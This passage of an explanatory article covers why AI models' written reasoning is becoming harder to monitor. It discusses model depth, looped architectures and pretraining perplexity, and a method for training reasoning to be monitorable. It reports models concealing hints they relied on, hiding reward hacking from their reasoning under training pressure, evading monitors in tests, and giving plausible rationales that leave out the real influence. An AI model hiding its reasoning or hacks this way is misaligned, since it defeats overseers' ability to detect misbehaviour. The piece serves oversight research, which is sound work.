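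Controllability doesn't always rise with each new generation, though. In October, Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody noticed when Google released the model because the benchmark didn't exist yet. General capability alone can't explain this control, or newer models would have overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro.

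### Two different claims about architecture

In Astra's system card, OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" that changes in controllability, which is how well the model can follow instructions about its reasoning, were "not differentially due to any architectural changes". Redwood Research wrote about monitorability, which is how much a monitor can learn from that reasoning. It said the cause of Astra's lower monitorability was unclear, but that the public evidence was consistent with greater depth being "a significant contributing factor". Although the two statements are about different properties, people have treated them as opposite answers to one question. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, for example, applied OpenAI's statement to the whole decline.

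Both could be right. Extra depth could let Astra write fewer steps, which would leave a monitor less to read without giving the model any control over the wording. Reinforcement learning could also have taught Astra to follow instructions about its reasoning, regardless of the model's depth.

The two abilities may still be connected, since OpenAI found that controllability rose along with what models can do without writing. A model that doesn't need its chain of thought to reach an answer can write something else there. When OpenAI gave Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Greater depth could have increased Astra's controllability indirectly, by reducing its need to write. OpenAI's statement in the system card didn't include an experiment that rules this out.

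When the story about Astra broke, Pachocki had claimed more broadly that monitoring was getting worse for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture. This claim is harder to reconcile with Redwood's view. But two months later, a study he had helped supervise identified architecture as a factor.

### OpenAI's November study

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* came out on 10 November 2026. Jeffrey Wang and 14 co-authors, including Pachocki, Korbak and Carroll, looked for the causes of no-CoT ability and controllability. They used these as stand-ins for monitorability and acknowledged that both are imperfect.

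Two things improved reasoning without a chain of thought. One was "some architectural changes", and the other was lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model as it stands after pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower this number whenever they pretrain a model.

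Better prediction would plausibly bring better silent reasoning, because human writing often leaves out intermediate steps. If a textbook gives the answer to the pencil problem without showing the steps, a model can confidently predict "50" only if it does the arithmetic before writing anything. A model that gets better at predicting such passages has learned to do more in a single forward pass.

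If this is the main cause, keeping reasoning readable will be difficult, because a company can choose not to add loops but can't easily stop improving its pretraining. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (5 December 2026), draganover gathered evidence for the same relationship and argued that architectural improvements can increase no-CoT ability further. draganover also asked every leading company to publish its base models' perplexity alongside their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI had done.

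With enough of these figures, outsiders could look for models that perform much better without written reasoning than their perplexity would predict. Such a gap would suggest that the architecture contributed, but it would understate the architecture's effect, because a better design can also lower perplexity, as Xiong and colleagues' feedback design did. A company that adopts such a design might therefore attribute its model's no-CoT ability to better pretraining, when the architecture was partly responsible for both that ability and the lower perplexity.

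The OpenAI study found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can training on text produced by other models. This agrees with what OpenAI saw while training Astra and gives some support to the company's statement that architecture didn't cause the rise in controllability. The researchers expected chains of thought to become harder to monitor as developers build more intelligent models.

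### Adding loops and watching the hints disappear

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect of architecture more directly by changing only the number of loops within a single model. They used ByteDance's Ouro models, which normally run their layers four times, and also ran them with six and eight loops.

In five of their eight tasks, they gave the model the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and checked whether the chain of thought revealed that the model had relied on it. A model may solve some questions without the guess, so the score takes this into account. If *a* is the success rate without the guess and *b* the rate with it, at least a fraction (*b* − *a*)/*b* of the successes must be due to the guess. If the monitor flags a fraction *f* of those successes, the score is

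$$\min\!\left(\frac{f}{(b-a)/b},\; 1\right)$$

Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right on its own and 80% with the guess. At least half of its correct answers in the second case then depend on the guess. If the monitor flags 30% of all the correct answers in that case, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

When the researchers told the smaller Ouro model not to mention the guess, its scores fell on three of the tasks as they added loops:

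| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed little change or no consistent pattern. Ouro's accuracy mostly stayed about the same with more loops, so the decline wasn't caused by the model breaking down. Unlike with Astra, shorter chains didn't fully explain the decline either. In some of the examples the researchers read, the model with more loops treated the user's guess as a check on an answer it had reached independently, or didn't mention the guess.

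They then compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. This comparison is noisier because the models also differed in training data and methods. Together, the two results fit Arike's view that how hard a model is to monitor depends on its depth, whether that depth comes from loops or extra layers.

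This gives Redwood's suspicion about Astra some support, but not much. The Ouro models have at most 2.6 billion parameters. ByteDance's team also cut the number of loops from eight to four after the first stage of pretraining, so running six or eight may have changed the models' behaviour in ways that wouldn't occur in a model trained with that many throughout. The declines were clearest when the researchers told the models to conceal something.

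### The institute's reports and the wider decline

Models other than Astra were also producing reasoning that was less useful to monitors. In May 2026, AISI had published *Loss of Oversight*, a broad assessment by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues of how oversight might weaken. *Loss of Oversight* drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. It covered pre-release audits and incident investigations as well as written reasoning, and concluded that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened.

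When AISI's results for Astra came out in September, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was too early to know whether they were part of a trend. On 2 December the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) bases this finding on the institute's tests of models before their release.

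OpenAI and AISI also found that recent models evaded monitors more often than earlier ones in tests of evasion, but monitors still caught nearly all attempts that required long or complex work. AISI therefore considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide. According to Phoenix Technology, AISI saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself.

The same outlet reported that Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models. A decline at more than one company makes it less likely that a design choice specific to Astra is the main cause. Architecture more generally could still be the main cause, since outsiders don't know how deep Google's models are or whether they use loops.

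### Pressure on the text, and an attempt to reverse it

Written reasoning can also reveal less because training puts direct pressure on it, a cause unrelated to depth or pretraining. Some of the clearest evidence is in Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Cheng quotes the card's analysis of a small training run, separate from any released model, that applied this pressure. During the run, signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading) rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

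In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate throughout. Because the two runs were otherwise similar, this comparison is stronger evidence than a correlation between models of different generations. The result confirms the 2025 position paper's warning about training on the chain of thought, but it probably doesn't explain Astra. OpenAI said it was fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind had affected that model.

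If training can make reasoning less informative, it might also be able to make it more so. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker, Anwar and two colleagues proposed an extra stage of post-training that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information:

$$I(C; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

*H(Y)* is the uncertainty about the output *Y* before anyone reads the chain *C*, and *H(Y | C)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. An empty chain reveals nothing and earns no reward, so the method targets the kind of gap OpenAI found most often in Astra. It also needs no monitor during training, which avoids teaching the model to evade one.

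The team tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. Training had compressed the first model's chains of thought, the second had learned to obscure its reasoning from a monitor, and the third had been further trained on artificial documents. All three became easier to monitor. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning nobody had degraded.

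But a reader can accurately predict a model's answer from a chain of thought that omits the real reason for it. When a patient's opinion swayed Astra, the model wrote a plausible medical argument for the answer it then gave. A reader would have known from that argument what answer to expect, so it could have earned a high reward even though it didn't mention the patient's opinion, the influence the monitor was meant to detect.
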